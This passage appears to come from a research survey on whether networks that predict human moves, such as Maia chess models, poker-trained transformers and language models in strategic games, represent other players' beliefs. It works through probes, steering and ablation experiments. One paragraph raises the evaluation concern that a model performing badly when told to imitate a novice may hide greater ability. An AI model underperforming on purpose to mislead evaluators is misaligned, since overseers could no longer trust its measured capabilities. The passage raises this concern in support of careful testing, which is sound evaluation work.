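A layer could also become this specialised by learning a shortcut, because the researchers trained and tested each layer only on positions where the best move deals with its concept. If the concept is that the black piece on e5 has too few defenders, dealing with it usually means capturing on e5. A layer could therefore do well by raising the score of every capture on e5. The low-rating activations would need to contain information about which pieces can capture there, but not about whether the capture is good. Testing the layers on positions where the capture is possible but bad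 would show how much of the improvement comes from this shortcut.

### Amplifying a threat

Steering does not retrain any part of the network to find the best move. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on part of the output of the second attention block. For each concept, they found the features that best distinguish positions with it from positions without it. They then multiplied the strength of up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20 and let the network finish its prediction. They chose the settings that worked best on training positions for each concept and rating.

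After steering, the network found the best move 42.7 percent of the time at ratings below 1200. The method multiplies feature activations by 20, so it can only strengthen features that are already active at the low rating. The accuracy of the original probes changed by less than one percentage point on average, so steering mostly affected how the network used the concepts rather than how well the probes could read them.

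Amplifying random features raised the score only to 16.3 percent. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero in any given position, so multiplying a random selection may change little. A stricter test would amplify features that are active in the position but unrelated to the threat.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses what it encodes. They don't claim that this is the rating's only effect, or that this change happens in the final layer, which does not receive the rating directly. They also point out that an AI model that performs badly when told to imitate a novice may be able to do much better, so evaluators should test it under other conditions too. Their experiments do not show that language models work in the same way, or that a model that performs badly is deliberately hiding its abilities.

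### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Litman repeated his ablation of Maia-3's attention heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. At each rating, he calculated the average depth at which the heads affect the score of a forking move:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer number, from 0 to 7, and $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing that layer's heads one at a time.

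Litman concentrated on positions where the fork is Maia-3's top move at every rating, to avoid comparing forks that the network plays with forks that it misses. The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps between ratings. It rose by 0.88 of a layer in total for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for the other kinds. More than half of the increase for knight forks came between ratings of 700 and 1100.

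For forks, both the depth and the network's confidence in the move increase with the rating. But Litman found that moves that leave a piece undefended also became deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 of a layer, while their probability fell, so confidence alone doesn't explain the depth. Quiet moves that threaten nothing shifted deeper too, so part of the effect is general. Knight forks shifted about half a layer further than the best other move in the same position, more than any of the puzzle themes he tested.

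The average depth can rise even if the early layers contribute as much as before. In an invented example, removing one head in layer 2 changes the fork's score by 0.6 at every rating, while removing one in layer 5 changes it by 0.1 at a low rating and 0.6 at a high one. The average depth, weighted by these effects, then rises from 2.4 to 3.5. Litman found roughly this pattern. A head in layer 2 made a nearly constant contribution at all ratings, while the contributions of two deeper heads to knight forks grew four- to eightfold. By a rating of 2500, those two heads accounted for 30 percent of the total effect.

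One of the deeper heads is especially relevant to the missed fork because, on a sample position, it seemed to link the square of a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could attack that piece and another one. In the running example, it would link White's queen to f3. But an attention pattern on a sample position is weak evidence of what a head computes, and Litman's earlier work on forks shows why.

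*Fork Around and Find Out Part 2*, by Litman, studied the smallest version of Maia-3. When Litman removed one attention head in layer 5, a knight fork stopped being the top move in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in that layer had this effect in no more than 11. He also compared forks with altered positions where the knight only gave check or only attacked the queen. Through most of the network, the fork's score was close to the sum of the scores for the check and the attack on the queen, so there was little sign of a separate signal for a fork.

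*Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* found that this head is not a fork detector. Removing it had almost no effect on forks by pawns but changed the scores of knight moves that were not forks. The head raised the score of a useful attack on the queen and lowered the score of one that achieved nothing. The heads that grow more important in the larger network may likewise respond to good knight moves in general.

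### How the two studies fit together

Stable concepts in Maia-2 can be consistent with shifting computation in Maia-3, because probes measure whether information is present, while ablation measures how much a component changes the score of one move. A probe could detect a fork equally well at ratings of 700 and 2500, even if the fork has a much larger effect on the move at 2500. The constant contribution of the layer 2 head fits this explanation well.

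The networks also differ in how they receive the rating. Monroe and colleagues designed Maia-3 to attach both players' ratings to each of the 64 input squares, so the rating can affect every layer. In Maia-3, unlike Maia-2, a low rating could therefore stop the network from computing some facts about the board. The deeper heads might compute something about forks at 2500 that they don't compute at 700, which would support the encoding hypothesis for Maia-3. Training probes on Maia-3 at different ratings would help settle this, but neither study did so.

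Both studies also leave a gap about the missed fork. Litman measured forks available to the player to move, whereas White overlooked a fork that Black could play next. Nobody has shown that Maia-3 uses some of the same machinery for both, though it would be natural for a network to do so.

### From a retained threat to a blind spot

At a low rating, Maia-2 often represents a threat but still predicts that the player will ignore it, so its predictions are a poor guide to what it has encoded about the board. The experiments looked only at concepts about the board, so they don't show whether the network also represents the player as unaware of the threat, which would require a variable about the player.

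The invented figures from the knight-fork example, a 30 percent chance of the mistaken queen move at 1100 and 5 percent at 1900, show how little the predictions settle. On the weighting account, the rating controls how strongly a fixed threat signal counts against the move:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mistake})}{1-P(\text{mistake})}=b-g(r)\,t$$

Here $t$ is the strength of the threat signal, $g(r)$ is its weight at rating $r$, and $b$ describes how attractive the move would be without the threat. If $b=0$ and $t=1$, the probability of playing the move is 30 percent with a weight of 0.85 and 5 percent with a weight of 2.94.

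On the blind-spot account, 60 percent of players miss the fork and half of those make the mistake, which gives the 30 percent. If only 10 percent miss it at 1900 and half of those make the mistake, the result is again 5 percent. On either account, the network has to represent the threat equally well at both ratings.

One advantage of the weighting account is its simplicity. The rating enters Maia-2 through a small adjustment to the attention blocks, and training rewards only accurate predictions, so a weight that varies with the rating would be enough. The account also explains the interventions directly, since a new final layer or a stronger threat signal would make up for the low weight. Karvonen's skill vector was similarly general.

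Players overlook some threats more often than others, and Maia-2 reflects this. It switches to the best move at different ratings in different positions, which is why accuracy in the table rises gradually. The weighting account can explain this pattern without a variable for what the player has noticed, despite the objection that a single discount for weak players is too crude to produce it. If some threats produce a stronger signal than others, or some mistakes are more tempting, the same discount will have different effects in different positions.

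The best argument for the blind-spot account is that attributing an oversight to someone requires knowing what they have overlooked. A chess teacher who watches a pupil leave a rook undefended sees the danger and also judges that the pupil hasn't seen it. If Maia-2 had stopped representing the threat at low ratings, it would have been imitating weaker players by missing the threat itself. The probes suggest that it still represents at least simple threats, as the teacher does. Estimating how likely a player of a given strength is to miss a particular threat would then be a sensible way to predict the move.

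The interventions are compatible with the account that the network keeps a separate record of whether the player has noticed each threat, because amplifying a threat might make the network treat it as more obvious and so lower its estimate that the player has missed it. The probes don't count against the account either, because nobody trained one to look for a variable for unawareness. The researchers did train specialised final layers that could recover the right response to one threat at a time, but this doesn't mean that the original network keeps such a record.

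The teacher also has information that Maia-2 lacks. A teacher may have watched this pupil miss the same threat a move ago, or know that the pupil never checks for knight moves. Yuan and colleagues ask that simulated students be consistent in this way, so that a particular misconception leads to the same kind of error on similar problems and throughout a conversation.

Maia-2 receives only the current board and the rating bands, so it always makes the same forecast for two players with the same rating in the same position. It could estimate how often players of this strength miss such a threat, and someone who thinks a teacher can judge a stranger's blind spot at a glance might call that estimate attribution. But it could not track whether this particular White has missed the fork, except through traces that earlier moves have left on the board. Maia-3 also receives earlier positions, so it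 is a better place to look for a variable that represents a player's blind spot. A test could use a probe to find the network's representation of the player's awareness, and an intervention to change that representation while leaving the representation of the threat unchanged.

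## Beliefs about hidden information in games

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board, so a record of the moves can't show whether White noticed a fork. Card games remove some of this uncertainty. The deal fixes which cards each player has seen, so an experimenter knows what each player could know and what each could only guess. The experimenter can also swap one hidden card for another without changing anything the player sees, so the swap can't affect what the player believes.

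An experimenter who knows which cards were dealt still doesn't know what a player believes. People forget earlier bets, and some think a particular opponent never bluffs. But if the experimenter also knows how everyone plays, they can use probability theory to calculate exactly what a careful player would believe. In simulations, experimenters can write the players' beliefs into the program.

### A three-card example

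Kuhn poker is a small version of poker with three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. Each player gets one card, and the higher card wins. Suppose you play a simplified version against a network, with several rounds of betting on the same deal. The network holds the queen, so you hold the king or the jack, with equal probability. In each round you either bet or check (decline to bet). You bet 80 percent of the time with the king and 20 percent of the time with the jack, as a bluff.

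Each bet multiplies the odds that you hold the king by four, and each check divides them by four. If $b$ is the probability that you hold the king, the chance that you bet in the next round is

$$P(\text{bet})=0.8\,b+0.2\,(1-b)=0.2+0.6\,b$$

| Your actions so far | Odds of king to jack | Chance that you hold the king | Chance that you bet next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Bet | 4 to 1 | 80% | 68% |
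| Bet, bet | 16 to 1 | 94% | 76% |
| Bet, check | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

After 20 rounds there are more than a million possible histories but only 21 possible values of $b$, one for each number of bets. A network can therefore forecast your bets as well as possible by tracking only $b$. Anyone who has that forecast can also work out $b$, since $b=(P(\text{bet})-0.2)/0.6$. So an ideal predictor has to track something equivalent to a probability distribution over your hidden card, whatever form it stores it in.

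*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) writes the forecast as a sum over everything hidden, such as the other players' cards, as the earlier chess formula did over a player's mental states. It also shows that, under standard assumptions, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, as in the formula for your next bet.

With a full deck, many different distributions over cards give the same chance of a bet, so one forecast no longer reveals the whole distribution. Forecasts of longer sequences narrow it down, but a predictor never needs distinctions that don't affect what happens. If you bet equally often with the king and the jack, your bets would carry no information about your card, and $b$ would stay at 50 percent.

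The number also might not represent cards. It could instead be the probability that you are a bold player, who bets 80 percent of the time with any card, rather than a timid one, who bets 20 percent of the time. Both interpretations give identical betting forecasts, as awareness and style did in chess. If the records include showdowns, when players turn over their cards, the two interpretations lead to different forecasts, because the network has to predict the card as well as the bets.

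### Your card and your belief about its card

One could loosely call $b$ the network's belief about your card, but it is not a belief that the network attributes to you, since you know your own card. The value of $b$ would be the same if you were a machine that followed the betting rule and believed nothing.

Your beliefs matter when you have to guess which card the network holds. Suppose in a new deal the network has the jack and you have the queen. There are two chips in the pot, and the network bets one more as a bluff. You think it bets 80 percent of the time with a king and 20 percent with a jack, so you put the chance that it holds the king at 80 percent. Calling loses one chip if the network has the king and wins three if it has the jack. On average you would lose $0.8\times 1-0.2\times 3=0.2$ chips by calling, so you fold.

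The network holds the jack, and its belief about your card is split between the king and the queen. You have good reasons to think there is an 80 percent chance that it holds the king, although it doesn't. The network would have to represent your belief separately from its own card and its belief about yours.

Now suppose the dealer accidentally shows you the network's jack, and the network receives this information. Your card is the same as before, so the network's belief about it should not change. But you now know the network has the jack, so you call. An experimenter can produce this situation by dealing the network's card face up in some hands. If a network has seen many such hands in training, it may have learned only that people call more often after seeing a jack. But the experimenter knows exactly when the player's knowledge changed, which a chess record never shows.

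### A network trained on poker hands

Kamel and colleagues looked for beliefs about hidden information in an 87-million-parameter network based on the design of the language model GPT-2. They trained it on more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, written out as text. Large, complete collections of poker hands are hard to get, so they generated the hands with simple programs. Each program estimated its chances of winning by simulation, then acted according to randomly chosen settings, such as how often it bluffed or raised. The network was therefore not trained to predict human moves, and the programs it learned from did not model what their opponents were thinking.

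The first test was whether probes could identify the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80 percent of the time, and a probe with an extra layer about 98 percent. The player's cards and the shared cards determine the rank without any uncertainty, so this result resembles reading the board from a chess network's activations.

In the second, more relevant test, Kamel and colleagues hid all the private cards except player one's and trained a probe to predict player one's chances of winning. Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulation, explaining about a third of the variation. The information was clearest in the early layers and faded in later ones.

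A player's chance of winning is a single number that depends on the other players' cards, but much of it is determined by cards the network can see. For example, a pair of aces is strong against almost any hand. A probe could therefore reach a decent correlation even if the network did not use the opponents' betting. Kamel and colleagues do not compare their probe with a predictor that receives only the visible cards, or with a network that has random weights, so it is unclear how much training contributed.

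The paper describes the stronger tests only as a research programme. These include probes for the range of cards each opponent might hold, a check that each new bet shifts the log odds by the right amount, and edits to the decoded belief to see whether the predicted action changes. Under the paper's theory, all three should work if the network stores its belief in a simple linear form. The experiments so far support the weaker claim that the network encodes something about hand strength.

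Interpreting even a successful probe for opponents' cards would require accounting for the programs' playing habits. A large bet could come from a cautious player with a strong hand or a frequent bluffer with a weak one, so an ideal predictor of these games would need a joint belief about cards and habits. A belief about an opponent's cards would still not represent what the opponent believes.

### Language models playing against hidden opponents

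Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, carried out a much broader set of tests on three language models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games with two actions, A and B, the opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three copies of the model each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
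- In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the uninformed player, the chameleon, is. If the word is "industrial revolution", a player might say "steam". The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or by guessing the word.

The researchers used linear probes, trained on the true answers, to read the model's activations just before it chose its action. They also asked the model the same questions directly. The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers about the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the matrix game, the opponent's card in poker and the identity of the chameleon. The model's answers were more accurate only for the secret word, where the researchers used a cruder method that compares the activations with the model's representation of each word.

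The probes can only use information that is in the activations, so the models did have some information that they did not report. But the comparison favours the probes, which learned from well over a thousand labelled games, while the models answered without extra training. In poker, the opponents were copies of the same model, so a probe could learn from the labels how large a bet this model usually makes with a high card. The model would need information about its own betting habits to answer equally well.

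Sobotka and colleagues use "internal beliefs" to mean the most accurate estimates of hidden quantities that a linear probe can read from the model's activations. They do not claim that the model has beliefs in the philosophical sense, or that it uses these estimates.

These beliefs all concern the opponent's card, strategy or role, or the secret word, and none concerns what the opponent believes about the model. The Chameleon would be a natural game in which to look for a representation of that kind of belief, because the chameleon needs to know whom the other players suspect. The probe for the secret word isn't evidence of one. The other players always know the word, so the probe can't show whether the model represents the word itself or their knowledge of it.

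### What the raw history already reveals

A probe might do the inference itself. If the activations contain only a list of the opponent's past moves, a probe can count the A moves and estimate how often the opponent plays A, even if the model never computed that estimate.

As a control for the matrix games with Llama, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt, including past moves, payoffs and the round number.

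The raw-history predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's action frequencies, so good decoding of those frequencies is weak evidence that the model had computed anything. For the opponent's type, the predictor stayed at chance while the probe scored well above it. The same was true of the game's equilibrium, which follows from the payoffs alone.

The arithmetic shows why the type is harder. The prompt describes two types of opponent, and the model has to work out which one it is facing. In one prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the opponent's past moves, the log odds in favour of the second type are

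$$n_A\log\frac{0.63}{0.28}+n_B\log\frac{0.37}{0.72}$$

If both types were equally likely at first, an opponent who has played A six times and B twice is about 34 times as likely to be the second type as the first. If the prompt had swapped the two probabilities, the same moves would favour the first type by the same ratio. A linear predictor gives each past A a fixed weight, so it cannot change that weight based on other numbers in the prompt. Since a linear probe on the activations succeeds, the language model must already have combined the moves with the descriptions.

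This is good evidence that the model computes a hidden variable about its opponent. But a type in this experiment is just a pair of probabilities, so it is a policy rather than a mental state. The researchers also did not run the control on poker. The size of a bet is evidence about a player's card, so a linear predictor that saw only the betting might do well there too.

In a harder version of the matrix games, the two types of opponent had different payoffs, and the model had to infer from the opponent's moves which payoffs the opponent was pursuing, a task closer to attributing a goal. The probes had been more than 75 percent accurate for the larger models in the simplest version, but here their accuracy fell, in some cases almost to chance. Yet Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94 percent of the time in the hardest version, more often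 than in the easier ones. They suggest that Llama may have played well by responding directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoff table, without working out the type.

The models' beliefs also became less consistent as the games went on. In the three-card example, every bet should shift the log odds by $\log 4$, no matter how many rounds have passed. Sobotka and colleagues correlated the shifts in the decoded beliefs with the ideal shifts. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. In the matrix games, Llama's shifts were about the right size early on but later became too small.

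### From belief to action

To test whether the models used their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations. In poker, for example, they pushed the model towards representing a higher card in an opponent's hand. They then checked whether its choice of action became more like its choice in games where the opponent really had such a card.

In the matrix games, steering moved the choices in the right direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss was close to chance. Steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also had no reliable effect, but that experiment used the crude word comparison that had worked badly as a probe.

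An opponent with a high card bets differently, so the poker games used for comparison differed in betting history as well as cards. Steering changed only the activations, which makes the comparison demanding. The weak effect could also mean that the probe's direction is only part of a more complicated representation that guides the model's choice. In either case, a probe that reads a belief accurately may still be ineffective for changing behaviour.

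In a second test, which did not depend on steering, Sobotka and colleagues calculated how much the model would have won in the matrix games if it had always chosen the best reply to its own decoded belief. In the earlier matrix game with the choices Up and Down, Up scores 8 against Left and 1 against Right, while Down scores 3 and 5. If the belief decoded from a model's activations is that Left has a 70 percent chance, Up would score 5.9 on average and Down 3.6, so a model that plays Down has failed to use that belief.

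The models often failed to reply optimally to their own decoded beliefs. Doing so would have raised the expected payoff in about 95 percent of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96 percent of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. Part of the problem was a trivial bias toward the action labelled A, which the model tended to choose even when its belief favoured B.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than steering did, though it did not consistently raise their payoffs. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models respond to explicit descriptions of their opponents. Its poker-playing models kept written profiles of the other players, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. Changing one score altered about a quarter of the models' actions, usually in the expected direction. These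 profiles are part of the input and describe traits, so the result does not show that the models form hidden representations of what their opponents believe.

The gap between belief and action is smaller in newer models. Sobotka and colleagues could not read the activations of commercial models, so they compared the actions of GPT-5.4 mini with its stated beliefs. The best reply to its stated belief would have improved the payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions to choose from, but in 28.1 percent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, stated more accurate beliefs in almost all the tests. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap in current systems is unknown.

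The gap may also be smaller in a network trained to predict human moves. These language models chose their own moves, and nobody had trained them specifically to play these games well. Training to predict other people's moves more directly rewards a network for using any estimate that improves its predictions.

### An early false-belief test for networks

*Machine Theory of Mind*, by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), introduced ToMnet, a network that learned to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents in a grid maze. One part of the network summarised an agent's earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do. ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, while a typical agent saw only the five-by-five area around it.

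The best-known experiment adapted the Sally-Anne test for children, in which a doll leaves a marble in one place and somebody moves it while she is away. An agent saw its favourite object, left to reach another target and then normally went back. While it was away, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent became much less likely to return to the old location if it could see the swap, but headed back as before if it couldn't. ToMnet predicted this difference, although it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. Its predictions showed the same pattern even when its training had contained no swaps.

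That last result resembles the goggles test for chimpanzees, because ToMnet had to predict behaviour in a situation it had never observed. But Rabinowitz and colleagues say that the first version of ToMnet could predict behaviour but not report beliefs. This version might have learned the more general rule that changes far from an agent have little effect on its next step.

In a later experiment, ToMnet had an additional output, trained to predict what the agents would report about where the objects were. It learned to do this from the agents' movements alone. However, its predictions of behaviour did not have to use this output, so ToMnet could predict a false belief and the resulting action separately.

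### A network with separate beliefs and desires

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network that does compute its forecasts from such variables. It predicts where simulated pedestrians are going on a map with 24 destinations in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of places it believes are closed. Every place is in fact open, so these beliefs are all false. For each trip, the pedestrian picks a category, chooses a destination in that category that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest route.

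The network makes its forecast in several steps:

1. It summarises ten of the pedestrian's other trips and uses the result to estimate its preferences, as a list of 24 probabilities $\hat{\pi}$. These are the desires.
2. It summarises five recent trips, combines this with the first summary, and estimates the probability that the pedestrian believes each of the 24 places to be open, $\hat{b}$. If the pedestrian has stopped going to a favourite café, for instance, it may believe that the café is closed.
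3. It summarises the part of the current route that it has seen, $z_\tau$.
4. A final component, the goal head, predicts the destination from these three results alone:

$$\text{forecast}=f(\hat{\pi},\hat{b},z_\tau)$$

The goal head does not receive the summaries of earlier trips, so information from those summaries can reach it only through the lists of desires and beliefs. Doering and colleagues call this a bottleneck. They trained the lists on the true preferences and beliefs from the simulator, which records of human behaviour do not contain. At test time, the network received only the routes.

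Because the lists are explicit, the researchers could edit them. When they replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with a list containing only places in one category, the predicted probability of that category rose by 34 percentage points on average. It rose by about 15 points when they used a less extreme replacement, the average of the network's own estimates for trips in that category.

Editing beliefs had a much smaller effect. When half the route was visible, the researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. The predicted probability of the destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. In the simulator, pedestrians never go to a place they believe to be closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. When the researchers treated all of a pedestrian's trips as one observation,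 the effect remained clear only for the new pedestrians.

The belief estimates were also poor. On average, about 13 or 14 percent of the places on a pedestrian's list were closed, so a network that marked every place as open would be right about 86 percent of the time. The trained network was right only 76 percent of the time, because its training put extra weight on finding closed places. It found some of them, scoring 0.39 on a measure that combines missed closures and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and marking every place as open scores 0. In a version of the simulation with more closures, the score rose to 0.52 and the forecasts depended more on the beliefs.

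The simplest explanation is that the beliefs were seldom useful for prediction. Removing them from the network changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Most places were open, and the visible part of the route already revealed a lot about the destination. Training gives a variable influence only to the extent that this reduces errors, even if the variable is labelled "belief".

Doering and colleagues also compared their network with one that had the same inputs and training on true beliefs and desires but no bottleneck. The second network's goal head read the summaries of earlier trips directly, and the beliefs and desires were side outputs. Each row of the table is a separate evaluation, so figures are comparable only within a row.

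| Evaluation | With bottleneck | Without bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, half the route visible | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| New combinations of false beliefs, half the route visible | 34.4% | 28.5% |
| Repeated training, few closures | 19.6% | 25.3% |
| Repeated training, many closures | 30.5% | 30.2% |

Neither design is consistently more accurate, and the bottleneck network's results varied more between training runs. Doering and colleagues conclude that its advantage is that researchers can edit its variables, not that it predicts better. A hand-written model with no variable for closures combined how often a pedestrian had visited each place with the assumption that pedestrians take nearly shortest routes. Once the whole route was visible, this model was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the bottleneck network, although it had the benefit of a built-in assumption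 about how pedestrians move.

The bottleneck makes it possible to forecast where a pedestrian would go if their beliefs changed. The other network has no editable belief that feeds into its forecast. To test these forecasts, the researchers made the same edit in the simulator and in the network and compared the new destinations. In the version with many closures, the network's top choice matched the simulator's in 18 to 22 percent of cases after a change of desire, but in only 6 to 8 percent after a change of belief. A random guess among 24 places would match about 4 percent of the time. So the network predicted the effects of changed beliefs poorly, even though it had an explicit variable for beliefs and was trained on the true answers.

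Applying this method to people would require a substitute for the true beliefs. Doering and colleagues suggest using events with a known announcement time, such as the closure of a station. If commuters change their route only after the announcement, the timing is evidence of when they came to believe the station was closed.

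## How a probe and an intervention could tell the two apart

To test whether a human-move predictor represents what a player has noticed, researchers would need a substitute for the belief records that were available for the simulated pedestrians. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run such a test, but two seem feasible, and most of what they require can come from published work on language models, chess networks and chess players.

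### What the representation would have to do

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use this information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. In one example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to mark the word as a noun, and changing nothing else, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

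In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for judging whether a language model has beliefs of its own, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The beliefs should be mostly accurate and cohere with each other, the same method should be able to read them across different subjects, and the model should use them.

Neither paper is about representing somebody else's mind, but their standards adapt well to the missed fork:

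- **Information:** a probe can tell from the activations whether this player has noticed the fork, and not just whether there is a fork.
- **Use:** changing the activations changes the forecast as noticing the fork would.
- **Error:** the activations can be wrong about the player, for example by marking the fork as missed when White has seen it.
- **Generality:** the same variable affects several kinds of forecast, and the same method can read it for other threats.

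Researchers can also check whether probes for related mental states are consistent. A player who has noticed that the knight can fork king and queen from f3 must also have noticed that it can reach f3, so if a probe detects the first, another probe should detect the second.

Philosophers disagree about the error requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant, because anything that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly. The requirement is more useful here, because a variable that only registers forks can be wrong about the board but not about White.

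### A precedent in language models

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes and interventions to study beliefs in short stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave each story to a small language model, Mistral-7B, with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained probes on each attention head to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could tell whether it was true. Most probes did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but some in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate.

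The researchers then steered the model along the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". Its accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 percent, while random directions left it at 33. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 percent, so the steering may partly have made the model more likely to give answers that contradict the facts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the share of stories where it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 31 to 58 percent. The same direction helped less with predicting what characters would do, raising accuracy in the false-belief versions of that task from 30 to 40 percent.

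The stories state whether Noor saw the swap, which makes the task easier than it would be in chess. Mistral-7B is also an old model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the leading models match people on many such tests, but that small changes in format can disrupt their performance. It adds that a model may describe someone's belief correctly and then fail to act on that description. A test of a chess network should therefore check several kinds of output.

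### Finding out who noticed

The first test would work well in a position where Black threatens a knight fork and it is White's turn. In the earlier invented example, 30 percent of players see the threat, and 95 percent of those defend. Of the players who miss it, 10 percent defend by luck. Researchers would need to find out which players saw the threat.

The simplest label is the move itself. If we assume that players who defend have noticed the threat and the rest haven't, we would be right for 91.5 percent of players in the example. But a probe trained on this label would mostly learn to read the network's forecast of the move, which is action prediction. Thinking time is a worse label, since a player may spend a long time on another part of the board, and it can't serve as both a label and a test. Later moves help only a little, because a player who defends one turn late may have seen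 the threat all along or only just spotted it. These labels are already available for millions of games, so they would be useful for checking a result obtained with better ones.

Eye tracking shows where players look, not what they notice. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tracked 17 experts and 17 novices as they looked for White's best move. Four of the problems contained what looked like a familiar checkmate but wasn't one. Experts chose much better moves than novices but spent about as much of their time looking at the area of the false checkmate (62 percent, compared with 63 percent for novices). A player may keep looking at an area because they are stuck on a bad idea or are checking how a better move would affect the pieces there. In an earlier experiment that Sheridan and Reingold describe, experts reported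 looking for alternatives while their eyes stayed on the familiar solution.

Gaze is better evidence that a player missed the fork than that they noticed it. A player who never looks near the knight or f3 has probably missed it, although experts can take in some patterns with peripheral vision. Gaze also partly reflects skill. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* reports that experts looked at the relevant pieces more than intermediate players did, and that this difference appeared within the first five fixations.

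Spoken reports are the most direct evidence of what a player believes. In one of Sheridan and Reingold's problems, 16 players chose the same second-best bishop move. When interviewed, six had not ruled out checkmate, and one said, "By moving the bishop in, it is a checkmate." The other ten thought the move would improve White's position. The move alone could not have revealed this difference. However, the interviews took place after the whole session, so players may have forgotten or reconstructed their reasons.

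The best label would probably combine players' reports with their gaze. Researchers could ask "What were you worried about?" right after White's move, before Black replies, and keep only the cases where the answer fits the eye movements. Asking about forks before the move would warn the player. Researchers should also ask the question after harmless positions, so that it doesn't reveal that something is wrong. If 200 players each faced 40 threats, this would give up to 8,000 labelled decisions. For comparison, Jiao and colleagues used up to 10,000 positions for each probe.

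### Probing for noticing

The network must receive input that distinguishes between players. This rules out Maia-2, which makes the same prediction for two players in the same position if the ratings match. Allie is a better candidate because it takes the whole game as input and also predicts thinking time. Participants could start a few moves before the critical position and play against a scripted opponent, so that many of them reach that position by different routes.

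Players notice easy threats more often than hard ones, and strong players notice more of both. In a mixed set of games, a probe meant to detect whether a player noticed a threat could therefore succeed by measuring difficulty or strength instead. To avoid this, researchers would compare pairs of similarly rated players in the same position, where one noticed the threat and the other didn't. They would count how often the probe gives the higher score to the player who noticed. A probe that measures only difficulty or rating would do no better than chance.

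The probe might still work out the answer itself, so the test needs a control like the one Sobotka and colleagues used, a predictor trained on the raw inputs. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what the activations add to such a baseline:

$$\text{gain}=\text{Perf}(\text{baseline and activations})-\text{Perf}(\text{baseline alone})$$

Perf is the probe's performance on new examples. The baseline would include the board, the ratings, the earlier moves and the clock. It should also include the network's move prediction, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the network predicts a defence. The network computes its activations from its inputs, so the activations can't contain information that the inputs lack. A gain over the baseline means that the network has put the information into a form that a simple probe can read more easily.

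A player who notices one threat may just be more alert at that moment, so some positions should contain two separate threats to test whether the probe can identify which one the player noticed. If neither the probe nor the baseline beats chance, the earlier moves and the clock probably contain too little information about individual players, and the test would be inconclusive.

### Changing what the network represents

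If the probe succeeds, researchers would move the activations along its direction, from "missed" towards "noticed". Harding requires this change to show up in the output of every plausible probe for the property, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay nearly the same. In chess, those other properties include the fork itself, both players' ratings and the clock.

The output should also change in the expected way. Suppose a language model is predicting the verb after "the man with the children". Erasing the information about whether the subject is singular should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. If the model switches to "was", the edit has changed something else. Likewise, marking the fork as noticed should make moves that prevent the fork more likely, not good moves in general.

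A stronger push will usually change the forecast more, so researchers could get almost any figure they wanted by adjusting its size. They should choose the size in advance, for example the smallest push that brings the probe's output up to its average for players who noticed. They would then use the same push for four forecasts:

- **The next move.** The probability of a defence should rise from 35.5 percent to about 95 percent.
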